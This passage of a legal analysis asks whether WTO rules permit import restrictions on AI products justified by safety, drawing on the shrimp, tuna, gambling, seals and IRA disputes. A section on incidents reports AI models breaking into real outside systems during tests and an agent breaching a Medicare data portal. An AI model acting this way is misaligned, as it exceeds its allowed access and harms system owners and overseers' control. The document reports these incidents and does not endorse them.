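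This exchange seems to have changed little. Lachmann notes that the definition stayed broad in the final Act, and concludes that the EU explained its plans to other members but adopted little of their input. He finds a similar pattern in disputes over Chinese cybersecurity rules. By November 2025, members had raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its encryption law 27 times, with no sign that China was willing to adapt them.

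Counts of these discussions usually group AI with other digital technology. Lachmann identified 47 concerns that members had raised about the digital features of products up to summer 2025, 25 of them since 2020. Only 28 of the 47 came under the WTO database's headings for cybersecurity, AI and connected devices combined, so fewer were filed under AI alone. A count published in mid-2024 found 51 concerns and about 500 notified measures on digital products.

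These numbers are small compared with the committee's total workload. By late 2025, members had submitted more than 61,000 notifications and raised 886 concerns about all kinds of products. At a meeting in early 2026, they discussed 70 concerns, 18 of them new. Business and Maritime West Africa lists cybersecurity among the subjects of the new concerns.

Few concerns become formal disputes. Lachmann counts 57 disputes that have involved the TBT Agreement, only 11 of which produced findings under it. Members raised all 11 in the committee, one of them only after the dispute had begun. An importing country that notified the example law would therefore probably hear the main objections long before it had to answer them to a panel.

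## Can AI safety justify a restriction that breaks the rules?

AI safety can justify a restriction that breaks WTO rules if the importing country shows first that the restriction is necessary for an aim listed in the general exceptions, and then that it applies the restriction in a way that satisfies the chapeau. The producer-based rule has a good chance of passing the necessity test, but the country-based ban would probably fail it because the importing country could examine each foreign model instead, as it already does for domestic ones.

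### The listed aims

GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV both include exceptions for public morals (paragraph a), the protection of life and health (paragraph b), and compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the agreement (paragraph d in the GATT, paragraph c in the GATS). Only the GATS includes public order. For all of these aims, the restriction must be "necessary".

| Risk | Best aims for goods | Best aims for services | What an import restriction could prevent |
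|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Compliance with computer-crime law; life and health if hospitals are at risk | Public order; compliance with computer-crime law | Little, if the attacker uses the model abroad |
| Help with biological weapons | Life and health | Life and health; public order | Misuse by residents, but not by people elsewhere |
| Loss of control | Life and health | Life and health; public order | Accidents with systems that operate in the importing country |
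| Harm to children | Public morals; life and health | Public morals; life and health | Much of the harm, because the child uses the product |

Protecting life and health is the natural aim for a law on frontier models. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body called this aim "vital and important in the highest degree", and a panel is unlikely to disagree.

Public morals are a community's standards of right and wrong, which can differ between countries. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* lists concerns that tribunals have accepted as matters of public morals, including censorship, money laundering, cruelty to animals and unequal access to digital technology. A parliament could therefore argue that chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves offend its society's morals, even if other countries tolerate them.

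Public order has a higher threshold. A footnote to GATS Article XIV allows a government to rely on it only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. An AI agent that could shut down a power grid would qualify. In practice, tribunals may not examine the threshold closely. In *US – Gambling*, Antigua complained that the panel had never checked whether the United States met it, and the WTO Appellate Body replied that the panel did not need to make a separate finding.

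The exception for securing compliance with other laws may justify an AI safety restriction, since the GATS names safety, privacy and fraud as examples. The importing country must be enforcing a law other than the ban itself, such as a statute against hacking. That law must comply with the WTO agreements and be part of the country's own legal system. In 2006 the Appellate Body rejected Mexico's defence of a tax on soft drinks as a way to make the United States honour a regional trade agreement. By the same reasoning, a country could not use this exception to enforce another government's promises about AI.

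International agreements do not automatically count as "laws and regulations" under the exception. *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel 2022), a study for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, describes India's attempt to defend a requirement that solar power companies buy Indian cells. India cited the UN climate convention and other international instruments, but the Appellate Body held that these did not qualify because they were not part of India's domestic law. A state that joined an AI safety treaty would likewise have to make it part of its domestic law before relying on it under the exception.

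### Is safety the real aim?

A panel looks at the text of a law, its history, its structure and how it is likely to work to decide whether it is a safety measure or an industrial policy, and the government's label does not settle the question. The most recent example is *US – IRA*, a dispute between China and the United States that a panel decided in January 2026.

The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American climate law, gave renewable energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used only American steel and iron and a rising share of American components. The United States did not contest that the bonus broke WTO rules. Its only defence was that the bonus protected public morals from unfair Chinese competition, theft, forced labour and coercion.

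*Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the panel accepted, and China did not dispute, that American public morals condemn theft and forced labour. The panel found that the United States had not shown that those morals also condemn everything it called unfair competition or coercion. Even for theft and forced labour, it found that Congress had not designed the bonus to protect morals. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the panel read statements by two cabinet secretaries and members of the Senate and found none that described the law in moral terms. The speakers talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. USTR, the American trade office, responded to the ruling by promising to keep supporting American jobs and "economic and national security".

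The structure of the bonus also counted against the defence. A project that used Chinese steel still received the basic credit, so the law did not seem to treat the steel as immoral. The steel rule also excluded steel from Japan, Canada and the EU, which the United States had not accused of any wrongdoing. The panel did not rule on necessity or the chapeau. The United States appealed in February 2026, so the WTO has not adopted the ruling, but a later panel could still find the reasoning persuasive.

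An AI law could fail in the same way if its sponsors had told the legislature it would help domestic developers beat foreign rivals. The border charge has another problem because it lets an unsafe model in once someone pays, much as the American law still gave a credit to projects with Chinese steel.

An importing country could cite a more lenient precedent. Colombia had raised tariffs on cheap textiles and shoes, saying that criminals used such imports to launder money. According to Naidu, a panel gave little weight to official statements that Colombia made after the dispute began. The panel found that the tariff was not designed to fight money laundering, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2016 because the tariff was at least capable of doing so. Colombia still lost because it could not show how much the tariff contributed to that goal. Under the Appellate Body's approach,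 a safety-case requirement would easily count as a safety measure, and the main dispute would be over whether it was necessary.

### How a tribunal decides what is necessary

The necessity test closely resembles the one for technical regulations. The Appellate Body describes it as a process of weighing and balancing, with these steps:

1. The panel considers how important the aim is. The more important it is, the more easily the panel will accept a strict measure.
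2. It considers how much the measure contributes to the aim.
3. It considers how much the measure restricts trade.
4. It compares the measure with any alternatives that the complaining country proposes.

The importing country has to make an initial case on the first three points. Here too, the complaining country has to propose any alternative, but the importing country must then show that the alternative would not give the same level of protection or is not reasonably available. An alternative is not reasonably available if the importing country cannot carry it out, or if it would involve prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties.

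The leading case on contribution is *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*. Retreaded tyres are used tyres with a new tread, and they have a shorter life than new ones. Imports therefore added to Brazil's piles of waste tyres, where mosquitoes that carry dengue breed and fires release toxic smoke. Brazil banned the imports, and the European Communities challenged the ban. They proposed better collection and disposal of the waste, but the Appellate Body did not consider this a real alternative, because disposal carries its own risks and the ban prevented the waste.

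The Appellate Body held in 2007 that a measure as restrictive as an import ban must make a material rather than marginal contribution to its objective. Brazil did not have to show how many cases of dengue the ban had prevented. It could rely on projections, or on reasoning tested against evidence, because some policies take years to have an effect. The Appellate Body gave measures against climate change as an example. In the later seals dispute, it refused to treat "material" as a fixed minimum that every measure must reach.

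Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres passed the necessity test but failed under the chapeau because Brazil had exempted imports from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, for a reason unrelated to health. Brazil added the exemption after a regional tribunal ruled against the ban.

The tyre ruling would help an AI regulator because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety rule has prevented. The regulator would still have to explain how refusing a product reduces the risk. That is easy for a robot that might injure its owner, but harder for attacks launched from abroad, which an import restriction does little to prevent.

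### A ban that was necessary and still unlawful

*US – Gambling* is the only dispute in which the Appellate Body has decided a defence under the general exceptions for services, and it has more in common with AI than most cases about goods do. Antigua and Barbuda had a large online betting industry with many American customers. The United States enforced three federal laws against such businesses: the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act. Although the United States denied it, it had promised to open gambling services to foreign suppliers, and its ban broke that promise.

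The United States argued that the laws protected public morals and public order. Reports and testimony from Congress linked online betting to money laundering, fraud, organised crime, addiction and gambling by children. The panel agreed that these concerns fell within the exception. It found specific evidence linking remote gambling to all of them except organised crime.

The evidence was that online gambling transactions were fast, numerous and practically anonymous, and that they crossed borders easily. Anyone could set up a betting site at little cost, and customers gambled alone, with nobody to notice a child or an addict. The panel nevertheless found that the ban was not necessary, because the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to negotiate.

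The Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2005. It reasoned that negotiation is a process with an uncertain result, so a panel cannot compare it with a ban to see which protects people better. Antigua had proposed no other alternative that the panel considered adequate. Since the panel had accepted nearly everything else in the American case, the Appellate Body concluded that the ban was necessary.

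The United States' defence failed under the chapeau because of remote betting on horse races. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American companies take bets by telephone or over the internet from people in other states. The United States replied that this civil statute did not repeal the criminal laws. But according to the WTO Appellate Body's formal conclusions, it had not shown that its bans applied to both foreign and domestic suppliers of remote betting on horse races.

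Antigua had also accused the United States of prosecuting foreign companies but not domestic ones. The panel had five examples: a prosecuted Antiguan operator, an American company with a case pending, and three American companies with no known prosecution. The Appellate Body found these insufficient without information about the whole industry and the authorities' reasons. An exporting country would therefore need more than a few examples to show that an AI regulator was treating foreign developers unfairly.

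Like online betting sites, chatbots can reach millions of people from another country, including children who are alone and users with false names. An importing country could use these similarities to defend a strict rule on remote access. But the American evidence in the betting case was about remote supply from anywhere, and the Appellate Body said the panel therefore did not need to study Antigua's companies in particular. A ban on models from certain countries depends on the claim that those models are more dangerous, so a panel would probably expect evidence about developers in those countries.

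An exemption could also defeat an AI safety defence. If the example law let domestic universities or defence contractors offer undocumented models to the public, it would raise the same problem as the horse-racing law in *US–Gambling*.

### Moral objections to how a product was made

*EC – Seal Products* extends the public morals exception to conduct abroad. The EU banned seal products because Europeans objected to cruel hunts, almost all of them outside the EU. The products posed no danger to buyers. The WTO's *EC – Seal Products* (2021), an official case summary, records that the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the ban was necessary to protect public morals.

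According to *WTO Seals* (2014), a legal commentary, the Appellate Body accepted that the EU's ban on seal products contributed to its aim by reducing the number of seals killed inhumanely and by keeping European consumers from being complicit in the killing. Canada and Norway proposed admitting products from hunts that inspectors had certified as humane. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this alternative was not reasonably available, partly because hunters spread across the ice would be hard to monitor. The EU then lost on the chapeau because of its exception for indigenous hunts.

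An importing country could make a similar argument for AI. Its citizens might consider it wrong to profit from a model whose developer had risked other people's lives, even if the finished product worked safely. This would support requirements about the training process, which are less closely connected to the danger from a particular copy. The argument would need evidence of public feeling, such as parliamentary debates from before the dispute. It would also be hard to believe if the government let domestic developers take the same risks.

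The finding about inspectors is more useful for the country-based ban. The importing country could argue that nobody can verify what a foreign developer did during training without help from a competent government there. That is plausible for secret training records or data-centre security, but much less so for a model's answers to dangerous questions, which the regulator can test from its own office.

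### Severe but uncertain risks

Many of the harms in WTO health cases were known before the disputes began. Asbestos had already killed people, and Brazil already had dengue. But no uncontrollable AI system has caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is.

A panel can find a restriction justified even if scientists disagree about the risk. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority opinion, and that it does not have to quantify a health risk. It also allowed each member to choose its own level of protection. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related risks.

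*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, which it argues is a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. The paper cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

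The argument is ambitious, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 1998, the Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle was part of general international law, in a case where the European Communities had used it to defend a ban on hormone-treated beef. The Appellate Body also held that the principle could not override the specific duties in the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant diseases. That agreement lets governments take provisional measures while evidence is insufficient, but the general exceptions have no such clause.

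Precaution can still affect the result through the necessity test. As under the TBT Agreement, a catastrophic risk and the freedom to choose a high level of protection both favour the importing country. An alternative that leaves a one per cent chance of disaster does not protect as well as a ban that removes that chance. But even if the importing country had a duty to reduce the risk of extinction, it would still need evidence that a country list does so, including evidence for each step from the imported product to the harm.

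Surveys of researchers would be weak evidence on their own. Repeated tests in which a model gave usable help with a pathogen would be much more persuasive, especially if an independent laboratory could reproduce the results. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* warns that trade panels have limited technical expertise and recommends that they consult experts but avoid repeating a government's whole risk assessment. That approach seems sensible for frontier models, although it favours governments that have documented their assessments well.

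### Incidents with domestic models

The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 are better evidence than surveys. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. These cases make it much harder for an exporting country to dismiss the danger as hypothetical.

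They also involve American models, so if the United States cited them to defend a ban on models from countries without AI safety laws, the complaining country would ask why the evidence came from American companies. In *US – IRA*, the panel treated American subsidies as evidence against the claim that Americans consider such policies immoral. That reasoning would not fully apply here, since lives are at risk whether or not a government has been consistent. But a government that restricted only foreign agents would have trouble arguing that the danger came from their origin.

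The same incidents would support a producer-based rule that applied to everyone. A government could say that it had learned from failures at home, tightened its own licensing and asked foreign developers for the same safeguards. Australia would be in a stronger position than the United States, because the agent that entered its portal came from a foreign company. But one breach by an American agent would not be evidence about developers in the other countries on an Australian blacklist.

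It is also unclear how much an import restriction would contribute to safety, because the models in Anthropic's cases escaped during the developer's own tests, not while a customer was using them. Refusing to let Anthropic sell a model in another country would not have prevented those break-ins. An import restriction would help prevent such accidents only if the importing country could use access to its market to change how the developer runs its tests.

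### Testing, licensing and monitoring

An exporting country that challenged the country-based ban would probably propose that the regulator examine each model instead. The importing country would struggle to argue that this is impossible, because the example law already requires the same regulator to review domestic safety cases. In a dispute over South Korea's rules for selling beef, Korea had made shops choose between domestic and imported beef to prevent fraud, but it dealt with similar fraud in other products through ordinary policing. The Appellate Body treated Korea's use of this milder method as a sign that an alternative was available.

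The importing country could argue that foreign models are different because its inspectors have no powers abroad and a foreign developer might hide records that a domestic company would have to produce. Those are good reasons to refuse a developer that won't cooperate, but not one that opens its records, pays for an independent inspection and submits its model for testing. A small country with no AI regulator would have a better case that checking foreign models costs too much, but it could accept reports from foreign laboratories it trusts.

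The complaining country could combine several alternatives, and they suit different products:

| Alternative | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each model before sale | Devices and downloadable weights | Tests can miss rare or hidden behaviour |
| Licensing developers | Remote models that change often | The regulator needs reliable information from abroad |
| Monitoring after release | Remote models, whose provider can detect misuse and cut off access | Nobody can recall weights that users have copied |

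The weaknesses matter because an alternative must protect people as well as the ban does. Monitoring alone would be a poor substitute for a safety case if a single answer could help someone start an epidemic. Testing and licensing together look much closer to equivalent, since the importing country relies on them at home. They may even protect people better, because the country-based ban admits a careless developer from a listed country without checking its model.

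An exporting country could challenge the producer-based rule differently, by accepting that some control is necessary but proposing that developers audit themselves or follow industry standards. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* predicts that panels will treat such voluntary methods as additions to binding rules, not replacements. For frontier models with dangerous capabilities, the regulator could also argue that it had no reason to let a company assess its own models.

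A country-based ban on chips contributes least to safety, since the banned chips can be identical to ones the importing country admits. The ban could reduce danger only if it persuaded the exporting country's parliament to pass an AI law and that law then restrained developers. Until then, the chip maker could sell the same chips to careless developers elsewhere. The importing country could control how chips are used within its borders less restrictively by licensing large training runs there.

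A dispute over European tariffs suggests how a panel might react. The European Communities charged lower duties on imports from certain developing countries that were fighting the drug trade, and argued that this protected Europeans' health by reducing the supply of drugs. In 2003, a panel found that the tariff scheme was not designed to protect life or health in the European Communities. A chip ban meant to change a foreign government's AI policy would depend on a similarly indirect chain of effects.

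### Two successes in 48 attempts

Governments have rarely won with the general exceptions. Rangel counted 48 attempts in WTO disputes up to 2021 and found two successes. The other 46 failed at these stages:

| Stage | Failed attempts |
|---|---:|
| The tribunal found the exception irrelevant or inadmissible | 8 |
| The measure did not serve the listed aim | 9 |
| The link to the aim was too weak, usually because the measure was not "necessary" | 17 |
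| The measure failed the chapeau | 12 |

Both successes were American conservation measures: a ban that protected sea turtles from shrimp nets, and the dolphin-safe label for tuna. The United States won each dispute only after losing and changing its rules. It defended both measures under the exception for natural resources, which requires only that a measure "relate to" conservation. That exception has no obvious application to AI laws. No government in the count won with a defence based on health, public morals or public order.

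The count makes the exceptions look weaker than they are. It leaves out *EC – Asbestos* because the Appellate Body decided that France had not broken the national treatment rule, even though the panel accepted France's health defence and the Appellate Body upheld that finding. It also leaves out disputes from before 1995 and cannot include the many safety laws that nobody challenged. Some disputes are counted more than once. Indonesia's defence of its food import rules appears as three attempts because Indonesia relied on three exceptions.

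Complaining countries also choose which cases to bring. Rangel reports that defending governments lose about 91 per cent of all WTO disputes that reach a final ruling, so a 96 per cent failure rate for the exceptions is less unusual than it looks. Public Citizen uses the figures to argue for changing the rules. They support its complaint that governments find the exceptions hard to use, but they are a poor estimate of the odds that a carefully written AI law would qualify for one.

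No defence seems to have succeeded in later rulings. In 2022, Türkiye failed to justify a rule that favoured locally made medicines, and Indonesia failed to justify a ban on exporting nickel ore. In the palm oil disputes, panels accepted the EU's environmental aims but found fault with how it applied its rules. The United States' defence of its clean energy bonus failed in 2026.

A government that loses a case does not always have to abandon its policy. After losing the seals case, the EU narrowed the exception for indigenous hunts, removed another exception and kept its ban. The 12 attempts that failed only under the chapeau had already passed the necessity test or its equivalent, so those governments could try to fix their laws without giving up their aims.

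## May access depend on the laws of the exporting country?

Access to a market may depend partly on the exporting country's laws, but the conditions are strict. The importing country has to accept foreign laws that work as well as its own and treat exporting countries evenly. It probably also has to give careful producers in countries without such laws another way in. The country-based ban meets few of these conditions. The conditions come mostly from disputes over American import bans meant to protect dolphins and turtles. The legal defense of the dolphin ban failed, while the defense of the turtle ban failed in 1998 and succeeded in 2001.

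### The dolphin embargoes

In the eastern tropical Pacific, yellowfin tuna swim with dolphins, and boats that net the tuna often kill dolphins too. American law allowed the American fleet to kill up to 20,500 dolphins a year there. A foreign country could sell its tuna in the United States only if it proved that it regulated its fleet comparably and that its boats killed dolphins at no more than 1.25 times the American rate for the same period. Nobody knew the American rate until the period ended, so Mexico could not tell while its boats were fishing whether it was complying.

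Mexico challenged the ban, and the United States relied on the general exceptions for animal life and natural resources. In 1991, a GATT panel held that these exceptions cover only things within the importing country's own jurisdiction. It reasoned that otherwise each government could dictate policies that the others had to follow to keep their trading rights, and the GATT would protect only countries with identical laws. The ban would have failed anyway, because the United States had not tried hard enough to negotiate and because the standard was set retrospectively, so exporters could not know it in advance. The panel thought that governments wanting to permit such bans should amend the GATT or grant a waiver, so that they could also agree on limits.

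The European Economic Community and the Netherlands then challenged a secondary ban, which shut out tuna from countries that had bought tuna from an embargoed country. In 1994, the second GATT panel rejected the view that the GATT's exceptions could never cover measures to protect things outside the importing country. It noted that the GATT lets governments ban goods made with prison labour, which may be abroad. But it objected that the American bans kept out all of a country's tuna, including tuna caught without harming dolphins. The bans could protect dolphins only by forcing other governments to change their policies, and the panel held that the exceptions did not cover such bans.

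A country-based ban on chips would fail the 1994 test, because it can work only by pressuring exporting countries to change their laws. A ban on robots is a less clear case, since it also keeps some dangerous machines out of people's homes. The secondary tuna ban closely resembles the plan by Trager and colleagues to exclude goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

As unadopted reports, the tuna rulings have only persuasive force, and the WTO Appellate Body soon took a different view.

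### The principle in the shrimp case

Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles in their nets. Turtle excluder devices, which are fitted to the nets, let the turtles escape. In 1987, the United States began requiring its own trawlers to protect turtles, mainly with these devices. Two years later, Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles.

A country could obtain certification if its waters posed no threat to turtles, or if its protection programme and rate of accidental captures were comparable to those of the United States. Some shrimp, including farmed shrimp and shrimp caught by traditional methods, could enter from any country.

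India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The WTO panel reasoned, much as the tuna panels had, that if one member could make access depend on other members' policies, all of them could, and exporters would face conflicting demands for the same product. It therefore held that no such measure could qualify under the general exceptions.

In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body reversed a panel's finding that a measure cannot qualify for the exceptions if it makes access depend on whether exporting members adopt a policy chosen by the importing member. It observed that this condition "may, to some degree, be a common aspect" of measures under the exceptions, and that most of the exceptions would be useless if the condition alone disqualified a measure. The passage refers to all ten exceptions in GATT Article XX, so it covers laws that protect human life or public morals as well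 as conservation laws.

Vidigal and Donoghue read the passage as permitting measures of this kind. The Appellate Body was a little more cautious and only refused to rule them out in advance. Still, an exporting country cannot defeat the example law merely by pointing out that it makes access depend on foreign legislation.

Section 609 passed the first stage of the defence because it related to the conservation of an exhaustible natural resource and the United States restricted its own trawlers too. At that stage, an AI law has to pass the necessity test, which is stricter. The shrimp rulings matter most for AI laws that pass it.

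### Why the United States still lost

The United States argued that discrimination is justifiable under the chapeau if it serves the conservation aim. The Appellate Body replied that it had already considered that aim at the first stage. The chapeau concerns how a government applies its measure, and exists to prevent abuse of the exceptions. Section 609 failed this test for several reasons.

The US statute required only a "comparable" programme, but in practice the United States demanded essentially its own. Officials checked whether a country required excluder devices and ignored its other efforts to protect turtles. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may apply one standard throughout its own territory, but held that it may not use an embargo to make other countries adopt essentially the same programme without considering their different conditions. An AI list would have the same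 defect if officials recognised only licensing and ignored countries that controlled developers through inspections and liability.

American customs also turned away shrimp caught with approved devices if the boat had been fishing in an uncertified country's waters. This was hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and suggested to the Appellate Body that the United States cared more about changing other countries' laws. An import restriction based on a country's AI safety rules would likewise shut out a careful developer whose country has weak rules.

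The United States also fell short on negotiation. Section 609 itself directed the American government to seek agreements with other countries, and protecting migratory turtles requires cooperation. The United States negotiated a convention with countries in the Americas but proposed nothing to the four complainants until after the ban had taken effect. Even then, it seems only to have exchanged documents with them.

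The United States gave fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean three years to adapt, and gave all other exporting countries four months. The shorter deadline resulted from an American court's order to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996. The Appellate Body held the United States responsible for what its courts do. It was also unconvinced by the explanation that the devices had improved, because exporting countries still had to write rules, enforce them and equip their fleets. India estimated that it alone had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The fourteen countries had also received much more help with the technology than the others.

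Finally, the certification procedure was unfair. Applicant countries had no formal chance to answer objections, received no written reasons, and could not appeal. A government could learn that its application had failed only by noticing that its name was missing from the published list. Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia were among those refused.

The Appellate Body found the discrimination unjustifiable and arbitrary. It relied partly on the cumulative effect of the defects, so it is unclear which of them would have been enough on its own.

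### The second shrimp ruling

The United States kept Section 609 and rewrote its guidelines in July 1999. A country could now be certified with a different programme if it was "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one. Shrimp from uncertified countries could also enter if they were caught with excluder devices.

Meanwhile, American officials pursued an agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. They circulated possible terms in October 1998, took part in meetings in Sabah and Perth the following year, and helped produce a memorandum of understanding in Kuantan, Malaysia, in July 2000. The memorandum's conservation plan was still unfinished when the dispute returned to the WTO.

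Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. Otherwise, Malaysia said, any government could offer to negotiate on its own terms, wait for the talks to fail and then impose those terms anyway. In its 2001 compliance ruling, the WTO Appellate Body answered that a duty to conclude an agreement would give every negotiating partner a veto. The United States had to devote comparable effort, resources and energy to its negotiations, but the negotiations did not need to have the same result.

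Malaysia's worry is reasonable, because it is hard to tell a sincere offer from a token one. The compliance panel acknowledged that "serious good faith efforts" could be a subjective test. It approved the American measure only while those efforts continued, so a government cannot hold one round of talks and then stop.

Malaysia also objected that the guidelines did not explicitly address conditions in Malaysia. The Appellate Body thought it sufficient that they were flexible enough to take those conditions into account. Pruzin (2001) reported the outcome as an American victory. The United States could keep certifying countries and refusing shrimp from those that did not qualify, unless the boat that caught it had used the device.

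### A checklist for AI

The chapeau of the GATS is almost identical, so the same conditions should apply to remote models as to robots and chips. Together, the two shrimp rulings suggest this checklist:

| What the importing country should do | Country-based ban | Producer-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hold domestic producers to a comparable standard | Partly, because domestic developers file safety cases but careful foreign ones cannot | Yes, if it has no domestic exemptions |
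| Accept different foreign methods that work as well | Only if the list has flexible criteria | Yes, if developers can prove safety in different ways |
| Admit a safe product from a country without an adequate law | No | Yes |
| Negotiate seriously with all the main exporting countries | Depends on the government's conduct | Depends on the government's conduct, but matters less |
| Give everyone similar time and technical help | Difficult, because foreign parliaments need time to legislate | Easier, because a developer can act alone |
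| Hear applicants, give reasons and allow review | Possible | Possible |

Careful drafting could fix most of the ban's problems, but not its refusal of safe products, which is the design's defining feature. To change that, the legislature would have to add a way for individual developers to qualify, like the 1999 rule for shrimp caught with excluder devices. The result would be the mixed system that also fits the services rules best, in which products from listed countries enter quickly and developers from all other countries submit individual safety cases.

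The "comparable in effectiveness" standard is harder to apply to AI than to shrimp, because nobody can count the catastrophes an AI law has prevented the way observers on fishing boats can count dead turtles. The importing country would instead have to look at what foreign regulators can do. It might ask whether they can inspect a developer, see its test results and stop a release. These questions leave room for different legal systems, as long as officials do not go back to looking for a copy of their own statute.

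The negotiation condition is awkward for governments that prefer to work with allies. Suppose the importing country spends two years drafting an AI safety agreement with five friendly governments, then sends India and China the finished text with a deadline. That would closely resemble the American conduct before 1996. Inviting all the main exporters to comparable talks would be safer, even if the importing country expected some of the talks to fail.

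The shrimp rulings concern negotiating with some countries and not with others. The Appellate Body's finding in *US – Gambling* that negotiation is not an alternative to a ban concerned necessity, an earlier stage of the test, so it does not contradict them. A government that applied the producer-based rule to everyone and negotiated with nobody could fairly say that it had not discriminated in its diplomacy. It would still run some risk, because in the shrimp dispute the Appellate Body also criticised the United States for acting alone on a problem that called for cooperation.

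Technical help could also matter. If the importing country's safety institute trained regulators from allied countries and shared its tests with them, a country that received neither the training nor the tests would have a good argument that it never had the same chance to join the list.

### When do the "same conditions" prevail?

The chapeau forbids discrimination only between countries where the same conditions prevail. A government defending the country-based ban would argue that conditions differ between Country B, which has a strict AI law, and Country C, which has none.

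If a difference in laws were enough to show that conditions differ between countries, an importing country could choose any foreign policy as its test, sort countries by it, and cite the sorting as proof. In the seals dispute, the Appellate Body tied the relevant conditions to the measure's aim and the WTO obligation it violated, and required the defending country to prove that those conditions differed. For an AI safety law, the relevant condition is therefore most naturally the danger that a country's products pose. Its statutes are evidence of that danger, but so are its developers' conduct, its regulators' record and the kind of AI it exports.

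Suppose Country C has no AI law because it has no frontier developers. Its companies make warehouse robots with small models that can steer and lift but cannot write code or discuss biology. A licensing law for frontier models would not make these robots safer. The importing country could follow Section 609 by certifying countries that pose no relevant threat and exempting harmless products, whatever country they come from.

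Under the shrimp ruling, a government also discriminates if it never asks whether its demands suit conditions in the exporting country. This could affect even the producer-based rule. If the regulator accepted reports only from a few auditors in rich countries, a developer in Kenya might be unable to afford one. Vidigal and Donoghue consider it an open question whether the chapeau requires governments to make allowances for producers in different conditions or only permits them to. The importing country could reduce the risk by accepting reports from any competent auditor, wherever it was based.

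### Can a country without an AI law of its own pass?

An importing country with no binding AI safety law would find it very hard to defend a country-based ban, because the comparison under the chapeau includes the importing country itself. If it had only voluntary promises from its developers, it would be refusing foreign products because their home government lacked a law that the importing country also lacked.

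The natural resources exception expressly requires a government to restrict domestic production or consumption too. In the shrimp case, the United States already had rules for its own trawlers when it banned imports. The exceptions for life and public morals contain no such clause, but the chapeau would probably lead to much the same result.

A country with no AI industry is in a better position because it can forbid anyone to sell a frontier model without a safety case, even if no domestic company makes such models yet. The law would treat a future domestic developer like a foreign one, so the country need not build an industry to prove that it would regulate one. A country that banned imports this year but started domestic licensing three years later could not make this argument for the years in between.

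A federation might have binding safety rules in only a few of its states or provinces. It could then argue that some domestic developers faced real limits, but an exporting country would point out that developers in the other states did not. National import restrictions would be much easier to defend if the safety rules were national too.

### The importing country's connection to conduct abroad

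The tuna panels disagreed about whether the exceptions have a territorial limit, and the Appellate Body has never settled the question. In 1998, it noted that all five turtle species covered by Section 609 occurred in American waters, although not every population did. On those facts, it found a "sufficient nexus", or connection, between the turtles and the United States. In the seals case, it left the question open again because neither side had argued it on appeal.

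Much of the example law has an obvious nexus with the importing country. A robot that might injure someone in a kitchen there creates a danger inside the country's territory, wherever the manufacturer is based. So does a foreign chatbot that gives a resident instructions for making a weapon. Nexus is a difficult issue when the importing country wants to control something that stays abroad, such as how a developer tests its models or guards them against theft.

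Disputes over palm oil offer the most recent guidance. The EU sets targets for renewable energy in transport, and palm oil can be made into diesel. When farmers plant oil palms on existing farmland, other farming may move into forests, and clearing the forests releases carbon dioxide. The EU therefore decided that crop fuels with a high risk of causing such clearance would gradually stop counting towards its targets by 2030. Oil palm was the only crop that met its definition of high risk, and Malaysia and Indonesia complained to the WTO.

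According to Vidigal and Donoghue, the panels in Malaysia's case (DS600, 2024) and Indonesia's (DS593, 2025) accepted that most of the emissions would occur outside the EU. The panels still found a sufficient nexus because climate change is global, so emissions anywhere affect the EU. Indonesia argued that the EU was interfering with its right to regulate its own farms. The panel answered that Indonesia could still regulate them, and that the EU was regulating only European demand for fuel.

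The EU still lost part of both cases because of how it ran the scheme. It had not done a timely review of the data it used to classify palm oil as high-risk. It had also promised an exemption for palm oil that producers could show was low-risk, but the criteria and procedure for getting one were deficient. The panels found that these failures made the discrimination arbitrary or unjustifiable. They also ruled against a French tax incentive for biofuels that excluded palm oil.

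An AI law could fail for either of these reasons. A list of adequate countries based on a two-year-old survey could miss new laws, new regulators and several generations of models. A producer-based rule would be little help to foreign developers if the ban started in January but the regulator was not ready to examine foreign safety cases until the following year.

### Does AI risk cross borders as emissions do?

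The case for treating AI risk like emissions is that both can harm people far from their source. A pathogen designed with a foreign model can spread to any country. Stolen or published weights can reach another continent in minutes. The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal caused trouble outside its developer's country.

But a tonne of carbon dioxide contributes to warming wherever it is released, and scientists can estimate by how much, whereas a dangerous AI model may sit on a company's servers for years without hurting anyone. It causes harm abroad only if somebody misuses it, steals it or loses control of it, and even then the importing country's defences may stop the attack. Many AI harms also stay within one country. If an employer in Country C uses unfair software to reject local job applicants, people in the importing country are not affected.

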